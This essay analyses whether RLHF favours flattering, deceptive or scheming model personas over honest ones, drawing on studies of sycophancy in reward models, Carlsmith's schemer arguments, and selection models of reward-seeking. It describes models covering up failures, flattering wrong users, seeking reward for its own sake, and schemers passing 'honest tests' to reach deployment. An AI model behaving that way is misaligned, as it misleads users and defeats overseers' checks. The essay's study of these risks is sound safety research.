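If training on approval promotes flatterers and deceivers, it must do so through the responses that raters see, most obviously through raters' mistakes. In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), a podcast interview, Emmons illustrates "deceptive inflation" with a child who sweeps things under the furniture, so that the parents think better of the situation than they should. The formal definition compares a system's behaviour with a reference policy, which is another way of behaving used as a baseline. This separates the error the system causes from the error people would have made anyway.

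An honest persona can't win approval by covering up failures, and even a small advantage from doing so may be enough for training to favour a deceptive one. Suppose both personas win approval for 90% of their responses on nine tasks in ten. On the tenth, the work has gone wrong and the rater can't check it. Honest reports of failure win approval 40% of the time on these tasks, and cover-ups 90%. Overall, the honest persona wins approval 85% of the time and the deceiver 90%. If evidence about the persona carries over between prompts, a deceiver that starts at odds of 1 to 90 against the honest persona overtakes it at the 79th approval. Otherwise, the deceiver gains only on the tasks that raters can't check.

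Training on approval may also favour models that pay attention to whoever grades them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) hypothesises that reinforcement learning encourages this because keeping track of what the grader wants reliably earns reward under almost any reward function. Honesty, by contrast, earns reward only when the grader rewards it. The paper cites earlier work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who found that reasoning about the grader increased over a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model. That run rewarded outcomes, so it is better evidence for the general mechanism than for an effect of human approval.

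Seeking approval for its own sake is also different from seeking it as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no extra instrumental reasoning. A persona with a hidden long-term aim has to work out that pleasing the rater serves that aim before it behaves the same way. So training could promote personas that care about approval without promoting ones with hidden long-term aims.

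A commenter on the Waluigi essay proposed a way that training could produce bad behaviour even if raters made no mistakes. Suppose good behaviour depends on some internal quantity that happens to be positive throughout training. Rewards strengthen the circuit that produces the good behaviour, but nothing tests what that circuit does when the quantity is negative. The commenter had checked parts of this idea. A program trained to balance a pole on a cart, with one extra input, became incompetent when that input moved far from its training value. In a small version of GPT-2, certain neurons normally took only small negative values, but the right prompt could make them positive. Someone replied that a program that incompetently drops the pole isn't skilfully working to knock it over. The experiments suggest that untested behaviour can break, but they don't show that it turns deceptive.

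### Can personas learn to hide?

When pressed to explain the causal path, the essay's author cited experiments by Ethan Perez and colleagues, then imagined a thousand characters with different goals. In this picture, RLHF starts killing the characters that behave badly, and the others see this and become deceptive to save themselves.

Another commenter objected that a network contains no such population, only a single belief state, such as "99% Luigi, 1% Waluigi", which each training step changes slightly. This is a good objection to the idea of a population, since nothing in the mixture formula allows one persona to watch what happens to another. But reweighting is still possible, because a single belief state can shift from 1% Waluigi to 2%.

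Conditioning can, however, produce what looks like learning to hide. Take a deceiver with a starting weight of 10% who gives itself away in one answer out of five. Raters reject those answers and approve all its others, along with everything the honest persona writes. After conditioning on one approval, the deceiver's weight has fallen to 8.2%, and its remaining answers contain no slips. If training treats each prompt separately, lowering β has no further effect, so the deceiver stays at 8.2%. Carrying evidence over between prompts helps a smooth flatterer, but it hurts this deceiver, because each new answer is another chance to slip, and twenty approvals reduce its weight to about 0.1%.

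The essay's author raised a further difficulty in the comments. The same output probabilities can be split into characters in many ways, and without a way to pick the right one, the theory risks being ill-defined, arbitrary or trivial. The problem is most serious for perfect mimics. On the rated prompts, a mixture of 90% honest persona and 10% perfect mimic gives exactly the same probabilities as the honest persona alone, so no number of samples from those prompts could distinguish them. The two descriptions differ only in their predictions for other prompts. The survival claim is therefore about how the trained network behaves on unrated prompts, and researchers can test it only on those prompts.

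### Settling for a good score

Another version of the argument holds that the highest-scoring policies are themselves the problem, whether RLHF or some other method finds them. An unusually large share of the top-scoring responses may score that high because they exploit raters' weaknesses. A developer could instead condition the model on a score that is good but that people regularly earn.

Developers can do this with a decision transformer. They put each text's rating before the text and train the model to predict what follows. Afterwards they write the rating they want, and the model continues with text of that standard. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a quantiliser, which chooses at random among reasonably good options instead of taking the best one.

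A hypothetical example shows why flattery can help. Suppose a base model writes 1,000 responses to a business plan, and raters score each one out of ten.

| Persona | All responses | Scored 7 | Scored 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 900 | 180 | 9 |
| Flatterer | 90 | 20 | 45 |
| Deceiver | 10 | 1 | 8 |

Conditioning on a score of 10 leaves the honest persona with 15% of the weight, whereas conditioning on a 7 leaves it with 90%. Conditioning on a 7 discards the responses that scored 10. RLHF with a KL penalty can't do this if the score is the reward, because e^(r/β) always gives the largest boost to the highest score.

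It also discards the nine honest tens, which may be the best advice in the whole set. The model also has to learn what text looks like at every rating, which is harder and tends to reduce performance. Some exploitation remains, and it grows with the score that developers request. Hubinger and colleagues warn that requesting a score far above anything in the training data could make decision transformers more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning if developers are careless.

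The method also assumes that honest answers usually earn respectable scores. If raters dislike hearing that a plan will fail, an honest answer might get a 3, and most answers scoring 7 would be flattery. Aiming for moderate scores protects against rare tricks that fool raters unusually well, but not against a common preference for being flattered.

### Whether conditioning is safer than RLHF

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, compared it with imitation and conditioning in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thought RLHF was probably not less safe than these methods when the models compared are equally useful. He was uncertain, suspected that the differences were small and thought that experiments would have to measure them.

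A reader replied that conditioning is safer because it keeps a model tied to its predictions about the real world, whereas RLHF changes those predictions. If training makes conversations more polite, for example, it also changes whatever the network associates with politeness, in ways that are hard to foresee. Christiano answered that almost all the differences the reader had in mind also arise from supervised fine-tuning, and that he couldn't see what safety property a model loses when it predicts human demonstrators instead of internet text. The best-known evidence offered that RLHF narrows a model's output supports him, because it came from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained with supervised fine-tuning and not with reinforcement learning.

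He did accept that a model that imitates people won't deliberately do things the people wouldn't, whereas a model trained with RLHF may find creative and harmful ways to earn a high rating. But this is a reason to imitate trusted demonstrators rather than to condition on approval. Another participant noted that training a model on its own best-liked outputs should produce much the same kind of persona as RLHF. The formula for t has the same implication, since filtering by approval and exact RLHF with a matching reward have the same target. If approval favours flatterers, switching from RLHF to filtering won't help unless the filter is weaker or selects for something other than the highest ratings.

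A third participant offered a different defence of conditioning, arguing that researchers should find a pure predictor easier to inspect. It may output a liar's words, but its training gives it no reason to disguise its internal workings. Christiano replied that he didn't yet understand the argument and that it felt like anthropomorphism or "magical thinking". Even if the argument is right, easier inspection would help researchers detect a deceiver but wouldn't make one less likely to win approval.

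Christiano's post also addresses deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training for the sake of some other goal. He considers how likely this is to appear despite simple countermeasures a completely open empirical question. He thinks the existing arguments make it plausible but can't justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%.

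## The reply that honest personas start with more weight

The usual reply to this argument is that ratings can favour flatterers and deceivers, but honest personas start with so much more weight that ordinary training never eliminates their lead.

### Why honest help should start ahead

Much of the expert advice in a base model's training data comes from textbooks, manuals, medical leaflets and forum answers. Most of the people who wrote these were trying to be right, and though they made mistakes, few meant to mislead. Frauds also imitate experts, but this works only because readers have learned to trust expert writing from a larger body of sincere examples. So when a prompt calls for a knowledgeable answer, a good predictor should usually treat the author as sincere.

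Sincere help also tends to please people. Someone who asks how to fix a leaking tap wants it to stop leaking, and will probably rate a plumber's advice above praise for what they have already tried. Flattery can win more approval than honesty only where the true answer and the pleasing answer differ, and even there it doesn't always. On most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, the reward tilt did not favour agreeing with a user's false belief.

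When two personas win equal approval, their relative probability depends only on the prior. This makes the perfect mimic less alarming, because if it is a thousand times rarer than a sincere expert in the base model, it stays a thousand times rarer after training.

### The cost of deceiving

Another argument is that honesty is simpler than deception. An honest persona has to work out what is true and say it. A deceptive one also has to guess what the rater believes, decide whether the rater would prefer a lie, and keep the lie consistent, and it can make a mistake at any of these extra steps.

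In the earlier example of covering up failures, the deceiver's approval rate was 90% and the honest persona's was 85%, but only because the deceiver always knew when to lie. If each misjudgement cuts its chance of approval to 40%, a deceiver who misreads one rater in ten also gets 85%, and one who misreads one in five gets 80%. In this example, lying wins more approval than honesty only if the deceiver misreads raters less often than the truth is unwelcome, so the deceiver needs better judgement when unwelcome truths are rarer.

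Flatterers avoid most of this extra work. If a user has already stated an opinion, a flatterer can agree without knowing whether it is true, which is easier than answering a hard question honestly. Even for deceivers, the base model has already learned to do part of this work, because predicting stories about liars requires tracking what each character knows.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines a more specific kind of deceiver, which he calls a schemer. It understands that developers are training it, and performs well so that it or other AIs can gain power later. It has to work out from its long-term goal that it should please the rater now, and keep checking whether it is time to stop. A model whose goal is simply to do the task or get the reward doesn't need this reasoning. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs the main advantage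 that others claim for schemers, which is that their goals can be simpler.

That claimed advantage comes from the number of goals available. Almost any long-term goal might give a model a reason to behave well in training, so training could settle on whichever one takes the fewest parameters to store. Being honest and helpful is one particular goal, possibly a complicated one. To estimate how many parameters a simpler goal could save, Carlsmith considers a model with a trillion parameters. If it uses at most 1% of them to store at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the network.

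A schemer can't save even that much, because it has to understand honesty to fake it. It saves only the difference between aiming at one concept the model already has and aiming at another. Carlsmith estimates this saving at 50 parameters at most, under rough assumptions about how efficiently a model encodes its concepts.

He also suggests that developers could make scheming a greater disadvantage in training by putting models under time pressure, making them reason in text that people can read, or setting traps that are hard to tell from real chances to escape. But he admits that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning might be too small to matter compared with other influences on training. Overall, he gives a probability of about 25% that baseline training methods would produce a schemer, if the model has coherent goals, understands its situation and is somewhat better than people at most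 things.

This is much more reassuring about schemers than about deceivers in general. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs trained on careless human feedback to fake good behaviour in various ways by default, because such feedback rewards it. A persona that fakes good behaviour just to get a high rating needs no long-term plan, so it avoids the main disadvantage he identifies.

### How long a head start lasts

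Critics reply that enough evidence overturns any fixed prior, provided the evidence carries over between prompts. If the training runs of Wang and colleagues had reached their exact optimum, they would have corresponded to about 93 approvals. That would have been enough for a flatterer with an approval rate 1% higher than the honest persona's, in relative terms, to overcome starting odds of 2.5 to 1 against it. With a 5% advantage, the flatterer would have overcome odds of 93 to 1, and with the 19% advantage from the earlier example, nearly 9 million to 1. At 19%, if the honest persona's starting odds are doubled, the flatterer needs only four more approvals to overcome them.

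This calculation counts every response the base model could give, however rare, but reinforcement learning can reward only the responses the model writes during training. In each of their language-model training runs, Soubki and colleagues used 1,600 questions with eight responses each, or 12,800 responses. In a run of that size, a behaviour that occurs on average once in 100,000 responses has an 88% chance of never appearing. Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), suggest that many current models finish training without certain reward-winning tricks because the models never tried them.

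So a low enough prior weight can protect a model completely, provided training is short enough. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores a related effect, "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which behaviours that start out common have an advantage because training reinforces them more often. Both effects help against exotic deceivers but offer little protection against flatterers, whose responses are common enough to appear in almost any training run.

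### Which characters the prior favours

The head start of honest personas may also be smaller than the textbooks and manuals in the training data suggest, because a persona's prior weight depends on the kind of character the prompt calls for. The training data contains plenty of honest experts whose work other experts could check, but few honest characters far more capable than the people judging them, since until recently the only examples were imaginary.

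Many fictional AIs scheme. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL 9000 hides the purpose of the mission from the two astronauts who are awake, and later kills most of the crew. In *Ex Machina*, a robot charms a visitor into helping her escape, then leaves him locked in. Fiction has truthful machines too, such as the android Data in *Star Trek*, but a story about an AI that gives accurate advice and is thanked for it has little conflict to build a plot on.

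This could matter even if raters never preferred a lie. Suppose that honest characters outnumber deceivers 99 to 1 among ordinary experts, but only 2 to 1 among characters of superhuman ability. If training rewards superhuman performance, it moves weight from the ordinary experts to the superhuman characters, and the honest share could fall from 99% to 67%. Soubki and colleagues call a trait that spreads this way a "hitchhiker". Their example is the male widowbird's half-metre tail, which they say accompanies the qualities that make a bird fit but doesn't add to them. I invented the ratios, though, and a model might equally associate great ability with scholars, who are mostly sincere.

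The Assistant's position also matters. People are often less frank with someone who can promote or dismiss them. An engineer may tell a colleague that a design won't work but tell the chief executive that it is ambitious. Similarly, the Assistant takes instructions from a user who may then judge its work. The relevant prior is therefore how often experts are honest with a superior who is grading them, which is probably lower than how often they are honest in print.

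Developers can shift this prior toward honest personas. Mallen and Shlegeris note that the motives developers intend may start with a high prior because developers make them prominent, for instance in a published specification of how the model should behave. A base model trained on many descriptions of a candid AI adviser has another character to draw on besides the courtier and HAL, and experiments can test how much difference this training makes.

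### Motives that survive selection

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model also includes prior weight and approval, but it doesn't assume that a network contains whole personas. It describes "cognitive patterns", which are any computations inside the network that influence its behaviour. A pattern could be as narrow as a habit of closing brackets or as broad as a wish for reward. It gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it.

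Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph to predict which patterns will gain influence. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. Arrows lead from the agent's actions to the tests and the score, from these to the reward, and from the reward to the pattern's influence on the deployed model. Further arrows lead from that influence to its possible effects, such as many paperclips in the long run. They then find a motive's aim on the graph and ask whether pursuing it would also increase the motive's influence.

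Whether training strengthens a motive sometimes depends on how the agent acts on it. Suppose an agent wants the log files to show a high reward. If it edits the files, training doesn't strengthen this motive, because the reward used in training hasn't changed. But if its best option is to pass more tests, the reward used in training rises along with the logged one, and training strengthens the motive.

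Three families of motive fit training as well as possible in this model:

- **Fitness-seekers** want influence over the deployed model, or something that leads to it almost directly, such as reward. A persona that wants high ratings for their own sake belongs here.
- **Schemers** want something that influence would help them get later, so they seek high ratings as a means.
- **Kludges** are bundles of narrower motives, such as passing tests, sounding confident and agreeing with the user, that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour.

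Honesty isn't on the list if the reward is flawed, because an honest model gives up reward whenever a false answer would score higher. But Mallen and Shlegeris don't think this rules out the motives developers intend. A model could be mostly honest and have a few weaker motives that take over where honesty loses reward. Training also rarely pushes behaviour all the way to the best possible score. They compare their account to Bayesian inference and warn against assuming that the motive with the most support from training must win, since each motive's starting probability matters too.

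They use "implicit prior" for everything that affects the outcome apart from selection on behaviour, including some biases of the training process itself:

| Consideration | What it may favour |
|---|---|
| Imitation learned in pretraining | Behaviour close to the base model's |
| Simplicity | Fitness-seekers and schemers, because one motive covers every situation |
| Number of possible goals | Schemers, because so many long-term goals lead to scheming |
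| Speed | Fitness-seekers over schemers, and possibly kludges over both |
| Loss of unused reasoning | Fitness-seekers over schemers |
| Prominence of the developers' intentions | The motives developers intend |

In a footnote, Mallen and Shlegeris say that strong enough selection outweighs the prior from pretraining, but not every other entry on their list. Their example of one that lasts is the loss of unused reasoning. A schemer needs some rule such as "please the rater only while this serves my goal". Redwood Research argues that if the second half of the rule never affects behaviour in training, it may disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. More training gives it more time to disappear, whereas the base model's bias towards honest characters counts only at the start.

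The reply that honest personas start with more weight relies mainly on the part of the prior that doesn't last. Simplicity, speed and the loss of unused reasoning may work against schemers, but in this account they mostly favour fitness-seekers and kludges, which can flatter.

Developers also select among finished models. In one method, which Mallen and Shlegeris call an "honest test", developers truthfully offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that cares only about reward accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to remove this tendency. An honest model has a reason to refuse, but so does a schemer that wants to reach deployment. Discarding the models that accept therefore raises the odds that a remaining model is honest rather than reward-seeking, but not the odds that it is honest rather than a competent schemer.

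### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

The variety of training may matter more than the amount. In December 2026, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Its framework for measuring training pressures, Trait Selection Decomposition, predicts that with computing power held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward.

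Suppose a developer trains a model for 10,000 steps. If the training is divided evenly among ten kinds of task, each task-specific habit has 1,000 steps in which to improve, but with 1,000 kinds of task it has only ten. A strategy that carries over from task to task can benefit from all 10,000 steps in both cases.

An earlier essay, *Physics of RL* (March 2026), builds a toy model of this competition. In each environment, a share p of the model's responses involves reasoning about what will earn reward. These responses earn R on average, and the others, which rely on skills specific to that environment, earn L. The expected reward is

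pR + (1 − p)L.

Training can raise p, R and L together. If it follows the gradient of expected reward, the log-odds of reward-seeking rise at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(R − L). When p is tiny, the log-odds hardly change, and L may reach R before reward-seeking becomes common. With only one environment, a low prior can therefore keep reward-seeking from becoming common, because it delays reward-seeking far longer under this kind of training than under exact conditioning.

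Adding environments favors reward-seeking if reward-seeking learned in one carries over to the others and local skills don't. In the essay's toy model, a lower starting probability of reward-seeking only raises the number of environments needed before it dominates. Each tenfold cut in that probability multiplies the required number by about the same factor. With enough varied environments, reward-seeking can therefore dominate from any starting probability above zero.

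That conclusion depends on strong assumptions, several of which the essay calls unrealistic. Reward-seeking has to earn more reward than local skill at the start and transfer well. The model also assumes that every response is one of two kinds and that improvements in local skill don't help reward-seeking. The essay proposes checking such assumptions in small language models, where researchers can measure each quantity.

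Like reward-seeking, arithmetic and the rule "say what is true" transfer between tasks. Training in varied environments therefore favors reward-seeking over honesty only if honest answers earn less reward in at least some of them. This is plausible with human raters, because some like warmth, some like brevity, and some like hearing that they were right, and a persona that works out what each one wants can please them all.

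Van der Weij and colleagues tested their decomposition in several reinforcement learning set-ups. Evidence on whether training produces reward-seekers is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found signs that it did in versions of o3, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model.

Behaviour alone can also be misleading. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) describes a model that could cheat on a coding task but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. The model is seeking reward, but its code looks like an honest model's.

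### What each side has to show

Defenders of the prior-weight reply need to show that honest personas start with much more weight than flatterers or deceivers in the situations that matter, such as when a user is wrong, hopes for agreement and is about to give a rating. The honesty of textbooks is only indirect evidence of that. Defenders also need to measure the odds after supervised fine-tuning, when training on ratings usually begins. Critics need to show that flatterers or deceivers win more approval across the training prompts, and that the weight they gain carries over to other prompts. For deceivers, this includes showing that they can predict raters' reactions well enough for lying to win more approval than honesty.

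Developers can measure both quantities for behaviours they can see. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes forecasts of how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning, based on how common each one was beforehand and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. They used a replicator equation, which biologists use to describe competing variants in a population, with one constant fitted to a single training run. The team used such forecasts to design filters and reward changes that reduced unnecessary formatting. Developers should be able to make the same measurements for open flattery, but not for an approval-seeking persona that perfectly mimics an honest one.

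The difference in approval needs more precise measurement than the starting odds. Suppose honest personas start 100 times as likely as flatterers, and flatterers have a 5% higher approval rate. If evidence carries over between prompts, flatterers become more likely than honest personas at the 95th approval. If honest personas start only ten times as likely, this happens at the 48th. If the original odds were right but the flatterers' advantage is 10%, it happens at the 49th. Here, a twofold error in the approval difference matters about as much as a tenfold error in the starting odds.

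## How much more approval flattery and deception win

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues measured the flatterer's advantage using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic collected to train assistants. In each comparison, a crowdworker had picked the more helpful of two responses. The researchers had GPT-4 judge the same pairs on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, was friendlier or better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these judgements. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on comparisons not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

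No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences consistently had one of the largest effects, although an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of winning.

Six points can still matter a lot. With β = 0.1, exact training on a 56% preference would multiply the odds of the favoured response over the other by about 11.

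GPT-4 credited a response for matching the user's beliefs even when the user was right, so this analysis mixes flattery with deserved agreement. For a cleaner test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared three kinds of reply to a user who states one: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic argument that the user is right. To make the sycophantic reply convincing, they sampled 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

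The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time, probably in large part because the bare correction gave no explanation. Explained corrections usually won, but they lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, the ones Claude 2 itself found most plausible. Unlike the explained corrections, the sycophantic replies had been selected from thousands of versions, so the test compared truthful replies of ordinary quality with the most persuasive flattery.

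Crowdworkers also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Five people judged each pair without internet access, and none of them was the user who had stated the misconception. Nobody was flattering these raters, so when they chose the false answer, they presumably couldn't tell that it was false. Such mistakes would help a persuasive deceiver at least as much as a flatterer.

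A reward model can also score a sycophantic reply above a truthful one. Sharma and colleagues took 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, that reply was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have chosen a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the 4,096 was truthful.

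### When the user is wrong

Shapira and colleagues ran a more even comparison. In one of their prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and says they think the answer is yes but aren't sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's stance and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 responses.

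The three reward models gave agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts and scored corrections higher on the other 60–70%. Agreement scored higher slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer with "Are you sure?". The percentages were about the same for all three models, so the largest was no better at rewarding corrections.

The two instructions come close to defining a flatterer, which always agrees with the user, and an honest persona. The flatterer scores lower on most prompts where the user is wrong. Suppose that the flatterer scores better on 7 of 20 such prompts, and that the better-scoring persona on each prompt has an approval rate 1.2 times the other's. If evidence carries over between prompts, the flatterer's odds against the honest persona are multiplied by 1.2 seven times and divided by 1.2 thirteen times, which cuts them to about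 a third. A deceiver that can tell the prompts apart would agree on the seven and tell the truth on the thirteen, and its odds against the honest persona would rise 3.6-fold. If evidence doesn't carry over, agreement becomes more common on the seven prompts and less common on the others.

The factor of 1.2 is invented, and the 30–40% figure is also rough because it counts prompts without regard to how large each tilt is. Shapira and colleagues warn that the instruction to be supportive may have produced a more encouraging style, which could have affected the reward models' scores independently of agreement. They didn't control for length or strength of sentiment. One of their prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which isn't a misconception. Large companies' reward models may also behave differently from these small public ones.

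### How raters' bias gets into the reward

A reward model can learn to favour agreement over correction only from mixed pairs, which contain one response of each kind. The gap between the two scores in a mixed pair represents the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing response. If the reward model fits the raters perfectly, the reward tilt equals the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs.

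Raters can therefore prefer agreement most of the time without producing a tilt towards it. For example, if nine in ten agreeing responses each beat a typical correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons. But the log-odds of winning are +0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, which average −0.09 across all ten, so the reward model would score corrections higher on average.

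Real reward models don't fit perfectly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the tilt is at least the raters' average log-odds minus

ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the raters' preference on mixed pairs, and all the actual and predicted shares lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, the correction is 0.22. That could cancel nearly all of a 56% preference, the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any one feature, since the log-odds of such a preference are only 0.24. By the same reasoning, it could also create a tilt of that size where raters have no bias.

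The raters' own bias might have two sources. They may like a reply that sounds supportive even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the user's mistaken belief and take a correction for an error. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second problem is worst when the person who writes a prompt also rates the responses, and that using separate raters would give less sycophantic models, but they didn't test this.

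### A penalty for agreeing

If developers can't remove the bias from the ratings, they could correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with a false belief. In the notation used earlier, M₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over agreeing responses and M₀ is the average over correcting ones. If M₁ is larger, the developer subtracts

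λ = β ln(M₁ / M₀)

from the reward of every agreeing response. Otherwise there is no penalty.

Subtracting λ divides each agreeing response's multiplier by M₁/M₀, so the average multiplier becomes M₀ for both groups and the share of agreeing responses stays at the base model's level. In the earlier example, where M₁ was twice M₀ and the base model agreed half the time, training raised agreement to two thirds. With β = 0.05, a penalty of only 0.035 would keep it at half. The penalty doesn't change the relative odds of any two agreeing responses or of any two correcting responses. Of all the models that agree no more often than the base model, the penalized model is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF target.

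The penalty requires knowing which users are wrong and reliably detecting when the assistant agrees with them. The detector could be another language model, a small classifier or a probe on the assistant's internal activations. But users often imply a belief without stating it, and a response can endorse a belief by leaving out facts that count against it. Training against an imperfect detector would favour whatever agreement it misses, so a subtle flatterer might keep its advantage even though an obvious one would lose it.

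Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their minimal penalty, so its effect on usefulness hasn't been measured. They cite earlier work in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy with a less exact correction, subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward and then choosing the highest-scoring response from several.

### Deserved and undeserved agreement

Most statements that users make aren't misconceptions, and agreeing with a correct statement isn't flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took account of this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which examined three sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF; data from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared four responses at a time.

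The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made a claim. A language model judged whether the claim was valid and rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In validation tests, about 92% of the model's verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched human verdicts. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

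| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Overall gap, in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

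Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. These figures don't adjust for other differences between the responses, but their margins over 50% are of the same order as the six-point effect that Sharma and colleagues found.

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. In HH-RLHF, the gap was over four times as large for valid factual claims as for invalid moral ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. They add that a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right could still learn to associate the reward with agreeing rather than with the user being right.

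The results from Chatbot Arena are more worrying. When users there made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap in favour of validation was 23.4 points, the largest reported for any combination of claim and dataset. Raising the stakes also increased the overall gap on Chatbot Arena from 7.8 points to 16.3, but reduced it in HH-RLHF from 12.5 to 2.9. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, so its large gap fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to settle it.

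Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." After 1,000 training steps, versions of a small Llama model trained on 20 such sets of instructions gave undeserved agreement 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for versions trained to favour the opposite of each value. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they expected this effect. Among randomly chosen values, some raised agreement and others lowered it.

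The same paper describes how context can increase sycophancy without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 finished models with a one-paragraph profile of the user placed before the question. Undeserved agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The user's profile changed which reply was likely in much the same way as the hospital leaflet did for a base model. A flattering reply from a deployed assistant is therefore weak evidence about what the ratings selected, unless we also know what was in its context.

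### Advice about one's own behaviour

People may be more open to flattery about their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,405 participants in the United States received either sycophantic or non-sycophantic advice about a conflict with another person. Participants rated the sycophantic advice 9–15% higher in quality. In the two experiments for which the paper gives a percentage, they were 13% more inclined to use the same adviser again.

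In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with one of two versions of GPT-4o. According to a preprint under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version was instructed to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The experiment therefore compared flattery with an adviser that disapproved of everyone, including people who had behaved well. An honest adviser might have earned better ratings than the disapproving one.

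The other two experiments offer a fairer comparison. Participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and the non-sycophantic reply agreed with that verdict, so it was probably right. Participants still rated the sycophantic reply higher, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 0.90 in the other, compared with 0.46 in the live chats.

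Participants also had trouble recognising flattery. They described the sycophantic adviser with words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the other adviser. After the live chats, those who had talked to the sycophantic adviser were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Developers who trained on these ratings would reward the more harmful advice.

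### From preferred responses to a preferred persona

These comparisons are between individual responses, but training changes a persona's weight based on everything the persona writes. An honest persona also agrees with users who are right, so the gap on valid factual claims gives a flatterer no advantage. A preference for a sympathetic tone gives the flatterer no advantage either, because it would only make the honest doctor kinder.

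The flatterer's advantage also depends on how often prompts contain a false belief. If raters approve 60% of replies that flatter a false belief and 50% of corrections, a flatterer that starts at odds of 1 to 10 needs 13 false beliefs to overtake the honest persona, even if evidence carries over perfectly. This assumes that the two personas do equally well on every other prompt. If only one prompt in 20 contains a false belief, overtaking the honest persona takes 260 approvals, nearly three times the 93 that corresponded to exact training in the experiments of Wang and colleagues.

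Rating data can't show whether rewarding a model's behaviour in one setting changes how it behaves in others. For example, Chatbot Arena's voters may reward a model for defending someone's bad behaviour, but only training a model on their votes would show whether it also starts to agree with wrong answers in chemistry.

### When raters see only part of the work

Datasets of comparisons don't usually record what a response concealed, so they are of little use for measuring how often deception wins approval. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied the question mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, an AI system sees everything relevant to its task, but the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file. The rater guesses what probably happened and judges the work by its expected value under that guess.

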